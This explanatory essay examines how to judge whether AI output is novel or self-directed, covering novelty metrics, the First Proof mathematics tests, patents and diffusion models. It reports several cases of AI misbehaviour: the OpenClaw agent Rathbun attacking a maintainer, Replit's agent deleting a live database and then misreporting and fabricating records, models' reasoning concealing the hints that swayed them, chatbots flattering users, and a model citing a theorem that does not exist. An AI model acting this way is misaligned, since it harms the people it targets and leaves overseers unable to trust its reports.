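It is also unclear who wrote the instructions. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites the agent to edit the file, and the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it may have picked up ideas. Shambaugh thinks some lines look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others read like AI text. If the agent wrote "Don't stand down" itself, no person gave it that instruction, but the line was still part of the starting state on 11 February. Earlier versions of the file and whatever the agent had read would explain how it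 got there. Dated copies of SOUL.md could settle the question, and Shambaugh had publicly asked for them before the operator came forward.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. Much of his evidence counts only against the last possibility. The account was active for 59 hours, day and night, and published the attack eight hours in. The posts also came too fast for a person to have researched and written them. This is good evidence that a program was at work, but the operator could have sent it a message at any time.

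The choice between the first two possibilities therefore rests mainly on motive and on the word of an anonymous operator who has reasons to play down their own part. Shambaugh points out that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble. On the other hand, the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. The operator also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but this comes between two denials, so a "not" is probably missing. The 75% seems a reasonable guess, though a single log file could change it a lot.

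That log file may no longer exist. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company had a full record. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator then deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. AI Investigations, a collection of resources on AI incidents, lists the case as "attribution blocked".

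Someone could still run a partial test by giving several models the text of the GitHub discussion, along with either the published SOUL.md or the OpenClaw default, and counting the personal attacks under each. This would show whether the combative lines make attacks more frequent, but not what happened on 11 February. The case also does not show how OpenClaw agents usually respond to rejection. To find that out, someone would have to count the agents that had work declined and moved on.

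### What a system says about itself

Some reports rest on the system's own statement that it has surpassed its programming. A statement is good evidence only when the speaker would be much less likely to make it if it were false. Language models learn from text that includes decades of stories about machines breaking free of their makers, so they can easily produce that claim whether or not it is true. A model also has no access to its source code or its developers' plans unless someone provides them, so it has little to compare itself with.

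An agent's statement can also come from its instructions. The default SOUL.md, which The Shamblog quotes, includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An agent that later says it is becoming someone may only be repeating the file. To test this, an investigator can replace those lines with a plain job description, ask a neutral question in place of "Have you surpassed your programming?", and count how often the claim recurs.

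Rathbun's statements about itself were unreliable. In one comment, the agent wrote that it had received guidance to stop arguing with maintainers only after the Matplotlib incident, but it named itself as the one who had deployed it and given that guidance. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against relying on it much, yet he later listed its claim about the timing as evidence that the agent had acted alone. AI Investigations describes another failure, in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, wrongly claimed that it could not be restored, and fabricated records.

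Experiments from 2025 found similar problems under controlled conditions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1. The network had not used that method, but people explain addition that way in the training text.

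In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

However, self-reports can partly reflect what is happening inside a model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey added the pattern of activity for a particular concept to a model's internal calculations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a claim to have surpassed one's programming is much vaguer than the name of a planted concept, and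 nobody has a known correct answer to check it against.

A self-report is most useful when it points to something an investigator can check. Rathbun published its own copy of SOUL.md on its blog, and the copy matched the operator's except for some missing lines at the end. The match is some evidence that the file was genuine, although the operator could also post to the blog. Rathbun was unsure who had written the file: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

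### When a chatbot announces a breakthrough

Many people have come away from a long conversation with a chatbot believing that they and the model had made a scientific discovery. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, by the LessWrong user eggsyntax (2025), sets out three checks for them. The warning signs include a conversation of more than eight turns, a memory feature left on, and a user who has never published peer-reviewed research in the field.

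1. Give a written summary of the idea, with its evidence, to a strong model that has not seen the conversation, from a new account or with memory and personalisation off. Decide beforehand how much weight its answer will get. The suggested prompt asks how valid and how novel the project is, whether the mathematics is right, and whether this looks like real research or like someone who has been fooled. It does not say that the idea is the user's own, because models tend to flatter the person they are talking to.
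2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis and design an experiment that could prove it wrong. Register the prediction publicly before running the experiment. (Pure mathematics needs a different check.)
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the evaluation, the registered prediction, the data and the analysis, and politely ask other people for feedback.

Step 1 removes the conversation and the memory to check whether the verdict is still favourable. For the same reason, eggsyntax warns against taking a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away.

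Readers who tried the prompt got mixed results. One submitted a deliberately dubious essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1's assessment was closest to the writer's own. Another reader asked GPT-5 Pro to compare several essays, and it ranked a long document it had helped write first, though the reader called that document "AI slop". A single favourable verdict is therefore weak evidence, even from a fresh account.

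The commenter Charlie Steiner made the sharpest objection to step 2, arguing that scientists often work without a hypothesis or an experiment, for example when they build instruments or find a simpler explanation of known results. He would instead ask whether the person knows the state of the art in the field. The author largely agreed, but feared that people who had been fooled would use any exception to excuse themselves. Steiner is right about science in general, but step 2 is still a good way for an unknown person to convince strangers. In computing it may take only minutes, since, as another commenter remarked, someone who thinks they have found a faster sorting method can just run it.

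Other commenters objected that a result can be correct and new without mattering to anyone. Whether it matters is a question for experts in the field. One commenter also criticised the prompt's question about novelty, saying that models readily answer "yes" to "Is this novel?" and that it is better to ask "Is there prior art here?" and have the model search for it. Models tend not to report that they found nothing, so an empty result is stronger evidence of novelty than a "yes". A person can also read any sources the search finds. When the essay on ageing came up, another reader remembered hearing a similar idea at conferences, searched for earlier work, and found a 2024 article on how ageing may protect against cancer.

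## Checking whether the output already existed

On 16 April 2023, the presenter Scott Pelley said on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that PaLM, a large language model made by Google, had taught itself a language. He said it had "adapted on its own" when prompted in Bengali, which he claimed it was not trained to know. James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that after very little prompting it could translate "all of Bengali", according to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*.

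According to BuzzFeed News, Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, found in Google's own paper on PaLM that Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data. The training data came to 780 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), so the Bengali share was about 203 million tokens. Even if a Bengali word takes four tokens, that is about 50 million words, or roughly 500 long novels.

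Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesperson said that PaLM had been trained to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali and English, but not to translate between them or to answer questions. This is a different and more interesting claim, because it concerns tasks PaLM wasn't trained to do rather than a language it wasn't trained on. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had been more precise a year earlier, when he said that PaLM had never been trained on parallel sentences in Bengali and English.

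Searching the training data for sentences that appear next to their translations is a way to check that claim too. Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster did this in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, published in May 2023, and found over 30 million translation pairs, in at least 44 languages, that had got into PaLM's training data by accident. PaLM had therefore probably seen some in Bengali. In small experiments, removing this bilingual material made models substantially worse at translating, though the effect was smaller in larger models. So Google may have been partly right that a large model can translate without many examples. The linguist Emily Bender separately objected to Manyika's claim because nobody had said what "all of Bengali" meant or how Google had tested it.

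Retrieval means producing something that already existed in the training data or in sources the system could search. Mitchell checked for it in a few minutes using one document. With her check and most of the stronger ones, finding a source can confirm retrieval, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

### Searching for the exact words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The n-gram novelty of a text is the proportion of its n-grams that appear nowhere in the training data. A sentence of eight words contains four five-word runs (words 1 to 5, 2 to 6, 3 to 7 and 4 to 8). If only one of the four appears in the training data, the sentence's five-gram novelty is 75%.

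Searching trillions of words for each phrase would be too slow without an index. Infini-gram, a search tool that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024, uses an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there, so all the places where a phrase occurs are next to each other. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. With five trillion tokens this takes about 43 steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

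OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, applies the same index to the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the more unusual ones and shows the documents they appear in. In one published example, OLMo solves a competition problem, and its calculation of the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, including the answer 210, appears in the training data. Anyone using the standard formula will write much the same calculation, and the developers warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

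Longer matches are much harder to explain as coincidence. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words from its training data.

Finding no match shows very little, because there are so many possible sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10^23, five-word runs. A text of 10^13 words contains at most 10^13 of them, since only one run starts at each word, so it covers at most about one possible run in 30 billion. Five words picked at random are therefore almost certain to form a new run. Real sentences repeat much more than random ones do, but even with Strachey's love-letter program, which only fills in blanks, close to 100% of the eight-word runs would be new.

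Copied text can also get a perfect score. If someone replaces every fifth word with a synonym, no five-word run survives, and the five-gram novelty is 100%. A translation into another language gets the same score. The measure can underrate new work too, since a new proof in analysis may be full of stock phrases such as "for every positive number there exists".

The length of the runs can change which text counts as more novel. William Merrill and colleagues (2024) compared text from a family of open models with text written by people. The models' text was more novel for runs of up to four tokens, but less novel for longer ones.

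In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Arkadiy Saakyan and colleagues tested whether n-gram novelty can measure creativity. They had 26 expert writers closely read passages by people and models and judge whether expressions in them were original, made sense and suited their context. Expressions with higher n-gram novelty were more likely to be judged creative, but about 91% of those in the top quarter for novelty were not. In text from open models, expressions with higher novelty also tended to fit their context less well. Ranking a model's sentences by n-gram novelty will therefore put many odd ones near the top.

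### Searching for the same meaning

A search by meaning can catch the copyist with the synonyms. It relies on an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of an output y as its distance from the closest document in the training data:

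novelty(y) = the smallest value of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)) over all training documents d

Here φ(y) is the embedding of y, and cos is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

The researchers estimate this in three stages.

1. They cut the training data into pieces of 512 tokens, compute an embedding for each piece, and find the 100 pieces closest to the model's output.
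2. They cut the output and those pieces into shorter chunks, from 50 to 500 tokens long, and compare them with a slower and more precise program. Each chunk of the output keeps the score of its best match.
3. They do the same for comparable human writing from outside the training data, and divide the model's scores by the median human score.

The third stage is needed because a raw similarity of, say, 0.6 can't be interpreted without a baseline. If the median for human text is 0.5, the calibrated score is 1.2, so the output is closer to the training data than typical human writing is. A score below 1 means the output is further away.

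Davydov and colleagues applied the method to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public training data, using an index of about 20 terabytes. When the models continued the opening of a human document, SmolLM's text scored about 1, and SmolLM2's was slightly closer to the training data. Without an opening to continue, both families produced text that was closer to their training data, especially in short passages. They conclude that models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than word-matching studies had suggested.

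They also looked at how novel correct answers were on particular tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the answers stayed close to the training data, presumably because there are few ways to write out a short calculation. Answers were more novel when the models rewrote texts, and more novel still on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong. The SmolLM2 models with 360 million weights gave more novel answers than those with 1.7 billion. Instruction tuning, further training to follow requests, made SmolLM2's answers more novel on every task.

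There are reasons to doubt the last two findings. The small base version of SmolLM2 answered only 40 GSM8K questions correctly, while the large one answered 394, so the two sets of correct answers are for different questions, which probably differ in difficulty. The index also leaves out everything except the pre-training data, so the search would count as new anything that an instruction-tuned model may be reproducing from its later training.

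The paper's own example raises another doubt, because the more novel answer is also the more dubious one. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the large SmolLM2 base model answered that it isn't harmful, and scored 4.88. The instruction-tuned version answered that gum can block the digestive system, and scored 0.51. The researchers had filtered for correct answers because nonsense is always novel, but the automatic marking accepted both answers, although the reference answer is that gum passes through.

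Davydov and colleagues warn that their scores are relative and describe collections of outputs. They say the method is not a tool for identifying memorised content or claiming where a text came from. So it can compare two models over a thousand answers, but it can't establish that a particular recipe is new. Neither kind of search works for most leading commercial models, because their developers don't publish the training data.

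### Searching the literature

Anyone can search the published literature, even when the training data is secret. In October 2025, ten supposed discoveries turned out to have been published already. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind over a thousand conjectures, and a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom records which are still open. Mehtaab Sawhney, then at Columbia University, thought problem 339 on the site looked too easy to be unsolved. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

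Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Weil deleted the post. The counts were right, and GPT-5 had found solutions in the sense of locating them in existing papers, but people read the post as a claim that the model had worked out the proofs.

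Using the label "open" as the baseline had meant judging novelty against what one person had read. The searches were still useful, because solutions to minor problems are easy to lose. For problem 1089, Google's Gemini found a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose author had solved the problem without knowing it. Someone searching for papers that mention Erdős might never have found it. According to Scientific American, most of the help AI tools gave with Erdős problems over the following months was also literature search, although models later produced some original proofs.

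A literature search can show that a result is old, but not how the model arrived at it. If a model produces a proof that matches one from 1981, it may have seen the paper in training, read it online or derived the proof independently. The proof isn't new in any of these cases. Testing what the model can do without a source requires a problem whose solution it can't have seen.

### Problems with unpublished answers

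Eleven mathematicians set up such a test in February 2026, described in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They posted ten questions with encrypted answers and released the key about a week later. Each question had come up in the research of one of the mathematicians, who had already proved the answer in about five pages or less but had not published it. Anyone could enter, and the models could search the web.

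To guard against leaks, the team tried roughly 20 questions on leading models and kept only those for which the models found no earlier answer. It also turned off the setting that let the companies train on its conversations, although Google would still store them for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

In the team's own trials, public models wrote confident proofs for all ten questions, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the proof for question 9 later turned out to be nearly identical to an existing one. A sketch of the proof for question 1 had also been online. Its author, Martin Hairer, had forgotten it on his personal website, and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had kept a copy, but the models still failed to complete the proof. The proof for question 10 is therefore the only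 correct one from those trials without a known earlier source.

The companies did better, but under conditions that nobody could check. OpenAI used a model it was still training and what it called "expert feedback" from mathematicians, although the rules prohibited human mathematical input. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six answers were probably correct. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* quotes him admitting that the method "leaves a lot to be desired". Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later reported that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one of the six. The public efforts together solved three. Google said that its system had worked with "absolutely no human intervention".

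Feedback on one attempt matters because it becomes input to later ones. An expert may only have said which attempt was correct, or may have explained why a step failed and so supplied the idea the proof depends on. The finished proof doesn't show which happened. Human help could explain the gap between the companies' results and everyone else's, but so could unreleased models or better software around them.

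In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves. Each system got the ten problems, one attempt and 24 hours, with no human contact. Beforehand, the people who wrote the problems had tested them on several models under an agreement that the companies would keep no data. They dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a reference from which the answer quickly followed. Two or three expert referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. A pass meant the solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

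| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the human proofs | About 5 pages or less | Up to 8 pages | Up to 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | The organisers | The organisers |
| Human help during the run | Prohibited but not checked | None | None |
| Who judged the proofs | Mathematicians, informally | Two or three referees each | Two or three referees each |
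| Best result for one system | 6 of 10, one disputed | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In June the best system was ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that calls several commercial models many times and has them check each other's work. It passed on six problems. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt, passed on five, and the other two systems passed on five and one. Some accounts give ProofCouncil seven, because errors at OpenAI's end kept ProofCouncil from submitting an answer to problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports "six or seven".

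Even though the answers were unpublished, a system could still retrieve a related proof and adapt it. Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently solved an old conjecture about paper Möbius bands. He changed the setting so that no system could simply cite his theorem. Before the test, he wrote that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting the earlier proof. Two of them reproduced its labels B, T, D and H without citing the paper in their solutions.

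The four matching letters are better evidence of copying than the shared argument is. Two people can find the same argument independently if it is the natural one, but they have no mathematical reason to choose the same letters.

Problem 3 is evidence in the other direction. The task is to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. The human authors proved it for all p up to 10^−46 by noticing a link to a known conjecture. ProofCouncil missed the link but proved the inequality for p = 2/k, where k is any whole number from 6 upwards, and the referees judged this result to be new. Problem 5 had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. ProofCouncil's proof differed from theirs and established a stronger result along the way. Neither proof looks like a copy of the unpublished answer, but both use published techniques, so they may still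 recombine known parts.

A citation in the output does not reliably show that the model retrieved the result. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem. Anyone who trusted the citation would have concluded that the result was already known and that the proof was correct.

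The third batch followed in October 2026, and First Proof (2026) reports that the systems solved all ten problems between them. ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. The organisers introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so submitting nothing could score better than submitting a wrong answer. Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted five answers, three of them correct. MerLean, another academic system, solved four. Humanize, the only entrant based on a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none.

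According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean had web search on. This made it even more important to keep the answers secret, since the systems could have found a forgotten web page like Hairer's. The referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, so readers could not tell what the model had taken from the literature in most of them.

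OpenAI's score rose from five in June to seven in October, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against pooling the two batches, because the problems and the marking both changed. With ten problems in each batch, a difference of two could easily come from the choice of problems. The scores also don't estimate how often these systems solve research problems in general. For example, the models had solved none of the ten June problems in preliminary tests, which makes that set harder than a random sample.

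### Models that have read nothing after a certain date

A problem with an unpublished answer can be used only once, and somebody has to solve it first. Testing a model on material that appeared after its training cutoff takes less work. RealMath, a benchmark that Abouzaid and colleagues describe, takes its questions from papers posted after that date. But a paper's results may already have been public before it was posted, through talks or an earlier version.

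Researchers can also choose the date by training a model only on older text. Economists do this because a model trained on text up to 2024 may seem to predict share prices in 2015 when it is reproducing them from its training data. To avoid this, Songrun He and colleagues (2025) trained ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, two series of models in which each model's training text stops at a different date. They used ChronoBERT to predict the next day's share returns from financial news. It did about as well as leading models trained on later text, which suggests that those models gained little from memorized data in this task. A group at the University of Zurich has trained models called Ranke-4B on historical text for historians to question. The earliest version's text ends in 1913, before either world war.

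Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026, comes closer to a test of new procedures. They trained it on about 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, then showed it a few short programs in Python, which dates from 1991, and asked it to write others. It solved few of the tasks, mostly with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. It could not have retrieved that program from its training data if the data really ended in 1930. But nearly all of the code was already in the prompt, and many old books explain how to reverse such a cipher.

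Keeping later text out is difficult because libraries record wrong dates and an old book may carry a modern introduction. Talkie could still give some details about the Second World War, so some later text had evidently got in. Asking about later events is a good check for such leaks, but it can miss leaks on subjects nobody thinks to ask about.

Failures by these models are also hard to interpret. Talkie learned from far less text than a current commercial model, so it may fail at a task simply because it is weak. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test: training a model on everything up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would rule out retrieval of the finished theory, provided no later text had leaked into the training data. But Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally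 equivalent as early as 1907, and he published a calculation of how gravity bends light in 1911. Judges would still have to work out how much of the theory the model had assembled from parts already in print.

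## Telling recombination from a new element

Whether an output is a recombination of known parts depends on what counts as a part. Every English text recombines 26 letters and a few punctuation marks, and every program recombines a processor's instructions. By that standard, Einstein's papers contain no new elements, whereas even an ordinary email contains many if the parts are whole sentences.

A primitive is a part or operation that whoever judges the output treats as already available. A recombination is an output built wholly from primitives by known ways of joining them. The question "is this only a recombination?" has no answer until someone has specified both the primitives and the ways of joining them.

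### Ten operations and a thousand chains

Suppose a program can do ten things to a number x: add 1, subtract 1, add 10, subtract 10, double, triple, halve, change the sign, square and cube. It joins operations by feeding the result of one into the next, and it always uses three. That gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 chains. The chain "double, add 1, square" turns 3 into 6, then 7, then 49, and for any x it computes (2x + 1)². That formula is nowhere in the code, but it is a recombination, as is everything else this program can produce. (The chains give fewer than 1,000 different procedures. "Add 1, subtract 1, double" just doubles.)

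Some simple formulas are outside this set, but whether they stay outside depends on which ways of joining operations the judge allows. Each column of the table adds to the one before it.

| Output | Chains of three | Chains of any length | Multiplying the results of two chains | Repeating an operation x times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2x + 1)² | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| x¹⁶ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
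| x⁵ | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2ˣ | No | No | No | Yes |

Squaring doubles the highest power of x, cubing triples it, and the other eight operations don't change it. Reaching x¹⁶ therefore takes four squarings. No chain of any length reaches x⁵, because 5 is not a product of 2s and 3s, but multiplying x² by x³ produces it. 2ˣ eventually outgrows every fixed power of x, so no combination of the operations in the first three columns can match it for all whole numbers, but starting from 1 and doubling x times produces it.

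So x⁵ is a new element if the judge allows only chains, but a recombination if the judge also allows multiplying their results. With loops, tests such as "stop if x is 0" and enough storage, a few operations like these can carry out any computation. A judge who allows all of that will therefore count anything a program produces as recombination.

Anyone who picks the primitives after seeing the output can reach whichever verdict they like, so it's best to write them down first. One reasonable list is what the system demonstrably had in its starting state. Another is what people in the field treat as a single step, such as applying a standard theorem. The n-gram counts used to search training data effectively treat words as the primitives, so they score nearly every long sentence as new.

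The length of the chain matters too. Ten known operations can form 1,000 chains of three, and picking out one of them takes about 10 bits of information. The same ten can form 10²⁰ chains of twenty, and picking out one of those takes about 66 bits. "It only recombines ten known operations" would be true of both, but it leaves out most of the work in the longer chain, which is choosing the operations and their order.

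### What human inventors combine

The US Patent Office's technology codes are close to a list of primitives for human inventions. Examiners label each patent with codes that describe the parts of the invention relevant to its novelty. Code 505/160, for example, covers measuring or testing with superconductors that work above 30 kelvin. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) counted the codes and their combinations in patents from 1790 to 2010.

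"Invention as a combinatorial process: evidence from US patents" reports that 77% of US patents combine at least two technology codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. About 60% of patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had, and the other 40% reused an existing one. These rates held for almost two centuries.

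New codes are much rarer. They accumulated as fast as patents until about 1870, then slowed sharply. Youn and colleagues estimate that there were about 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century, and the list had grown to only about 161,000 when they wrote. Those codes still allow about 13 billion pairs, although many would be useless, like the espresso-making toothbrush the researchers mention.

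Most of what human inventors have patented in the past century is recombination, so if recombination ruled out novelty, those inventions would not be new. "It only recombines what it was given" is therefore a weak objection to a machine's output, unless the person making it would also apply it to human inventions such as the jet engine's components.

The codes are an imperfect list. When the office adds a code, it also applies it to older patents that used the same technology. A technology that nobody recognised as separate until 1950 may therefore be dated to the 1860s, which would make the early stock of parts look larger than it seemed at the time. The early burst of new codes also came partly from inventors registering things that already existed. The 40% of patents with a familiar combination still had to be new to be granted, so the codes are too coarse to show what was new about them.

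The distance between the combined parts doesn't settle the question either. Each code belongs to one of 474 broad classes. Among patents with several codes, the share whose codes all came from one class was about half before 1930, fell to about 30% after the Second World War, and has since returned to about half. The patent on recombinant DNA, which is widely considered important, has 20 of its 24 codes in the same class.

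### Changing the rules

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, divided creativity into three types, which researchers still use to sort machine output. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as a pun does. Exploratory creativity finds something new within accepted rules, such as another chorale in the style of Bach. Transformational creativity changes the rules to allow things that were impossible before. Boden's favourite example was the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring when his colleagues' theory allowed only chains. She also distinguished ideas that are new to their creator from those that are new in history.

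It is hard to apply these types without knowing what the rules are. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, made them more exact with four ingredients:

- U, the universe of everything possible, including unfinished ideas
- R, the rules that mark out the accepted part of U
- T, one creator's technique for searching
- E, the rules for judging what the search finds

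Boden had not distinguished R from T. In the example of the ten operations, U could be every procedure that turns one number into another, while R accepts only chains of three of the ten operations. Squaring three times gives x⁸, so R accepts it. But a program that always begins by doubling will never find x⁸, because it has only two steps left and x⁸ takes three squarings. The program needs a new T to find x⁸ and a new R to get x⁵. Wiggins compares an expert organist with a beginner, both harmonising a tune in Bach's style, who follow the same R although the expert has a far better T.

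Boden held that changing the rules is generally a more significant achievement than working within them. Wiggins shows that this doesn't follow. A rule change might admit only one extra item, and a dull one, while an item the old rules allowed might be so hard to find that finding it is a major achievement. Observers often can't tell whether a creator searched harder, changed technique or changed the rules.

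A deeper objection to treating transformation as special is that rules are strings of symbols, so a program can search through sets of rules just as it searches through chains. Transformation is then only exploration one level up. Wiggins accepts this and makes it the centre of his account, using the same formalism for both levels.

The objection is right that changing the rules does not take a program beyond its code. The code and the inputs determine which sets of rules the program can reach, as they did for the coding agents that rewrote themselves. But the two levels differ in how much a change makes available. Adding a formula to the accepted list adds only that formula, while adding an eleventh operation to the existing ten adds 331 possible chains of three operations (11³ − 10³). So a judge can ask how many useful outputs a change made possible, which seems a better guide than the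 label "transformational". Wiggins's condition for a valuable transformation is weaker, since it requires only one new item that counts as valuable under E.

Wiggins also requires that the creator be in some sense aware of its rules, and counts anything else as a happy accident. There is no agreed test for awareness in a program. It is much easier to check whether the program stores its rules where it can read and edit them.

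Another of his terms, aberration, is more useful for judging surprising output. It describes cases where T produces something that R does not accept. Suppose the chain program's search routine occasionally adds a fourth step, so the program prints x¹⁶. This output breaks the rule of three, but the search routine produced it in the normal way. Similarly, a program that breaks the conventions of chess commentary or sonnets may still be following its code, though the break is easily mistaken for a departure from it.

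### Images made from patches

For some image generators, we can write down almost completely what the parts are and how they are joined. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. It is trained on pictures with added noise and learns which direction to change each pixel to remove the noise.

A network that learned this denoising task perfectly from a finite set of pictures could only reproduce them. At each step it would estimate which training picture the noisy image came from and move the image towards it. The image would then resemble that picture more, the estimate would become more certain, and the process would end in a copy. But real diffusion models make pictures far from anything in their training data. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, therefore look for the source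 of this originality in how the networks fall short of their training objective.

Kamb and Ganguli identify two limits on a convolutional network: it calculates how to change a pixel only from the patch around it, and it applies the same calculation wherever the patch is in the picture. With these limits, the best the network can do is estimate which training patch each neighbourhood came from. Distant parts of the image can match patches from different training pictures and positions, so the finished image is a mosaic of those patches. They prove that if the process converges, each pixel ends with exactly the colour at the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble.

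Their simplest case has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Every pixel in a finished image must match the majority colour in its patch. Vertical stripes satisfy this if each is at least two pixels wide, because every pixel then matches at least six of the nine pixels in its patch. On a grid of 32 × 32 pixels whose opposite edges join up, there are 4,870,844 such striped images, and none was in the training data.

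To test the theory, the researchers gave their formula and trained networks the same noise and compared the resulting pictures. They measured the match with r², which is 1 when the prediction is perfect. On four collections of small images (digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces), the median r² for the best-matching type of network was between 0.90 and 0.96. But they had to measure the patch size from the trained networks, and it shrinks as the picture takes shape. The theory also reproduces mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image becomes a leg without information about how many legs there already are.

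These pictures only recombine patches, but the three-legged trousers are a new, unrequested element if we take whole garments as the primitives instead.

The theory fits less well once a network has attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect each other. On 100 images from one such network, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory in which the network only copies. Many of the images looked as if the network had cut a coherent object out of the predicted mosaic. The proof still holds for the idealised networks it describes. But Kamb and Ganguli tested small networks on tiny images, so their results don't establish how much of a picture from a large current generator, with attention and a written prompt, comes from patches.

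### Counting valid new combinations

A system may have all the parts and still fail to combine them in new ways. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with four tasks small enough for a program to check whether each output is valid and whether it was in the training data.

Two of the tasks imitate combinational creativity. In sibling discovery, each "parent" is linked to its own "children", and a valid output names two children and then the parent they share. If the training data contain (a₁, a₂, A) and (a₂, a₃, A), then (a₁, a₃, A) is a valid new output. The researchers compare this to the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", where two unrelated words both connect to a third. In triangle discovery, the model must name three points that are all linked to one another.

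The other two tasks imitate exploratory creativity. The model writes a scrambled list of links that form a circle or a line when put in the right order. Renaming the points doesn't make a list new, because the scrambling has to be different. The researchers compare renaming to writing the same story with different characters.

The score for all four tasks is

score = (different valid outputs that were not in the training data) ÷ (all outputs)

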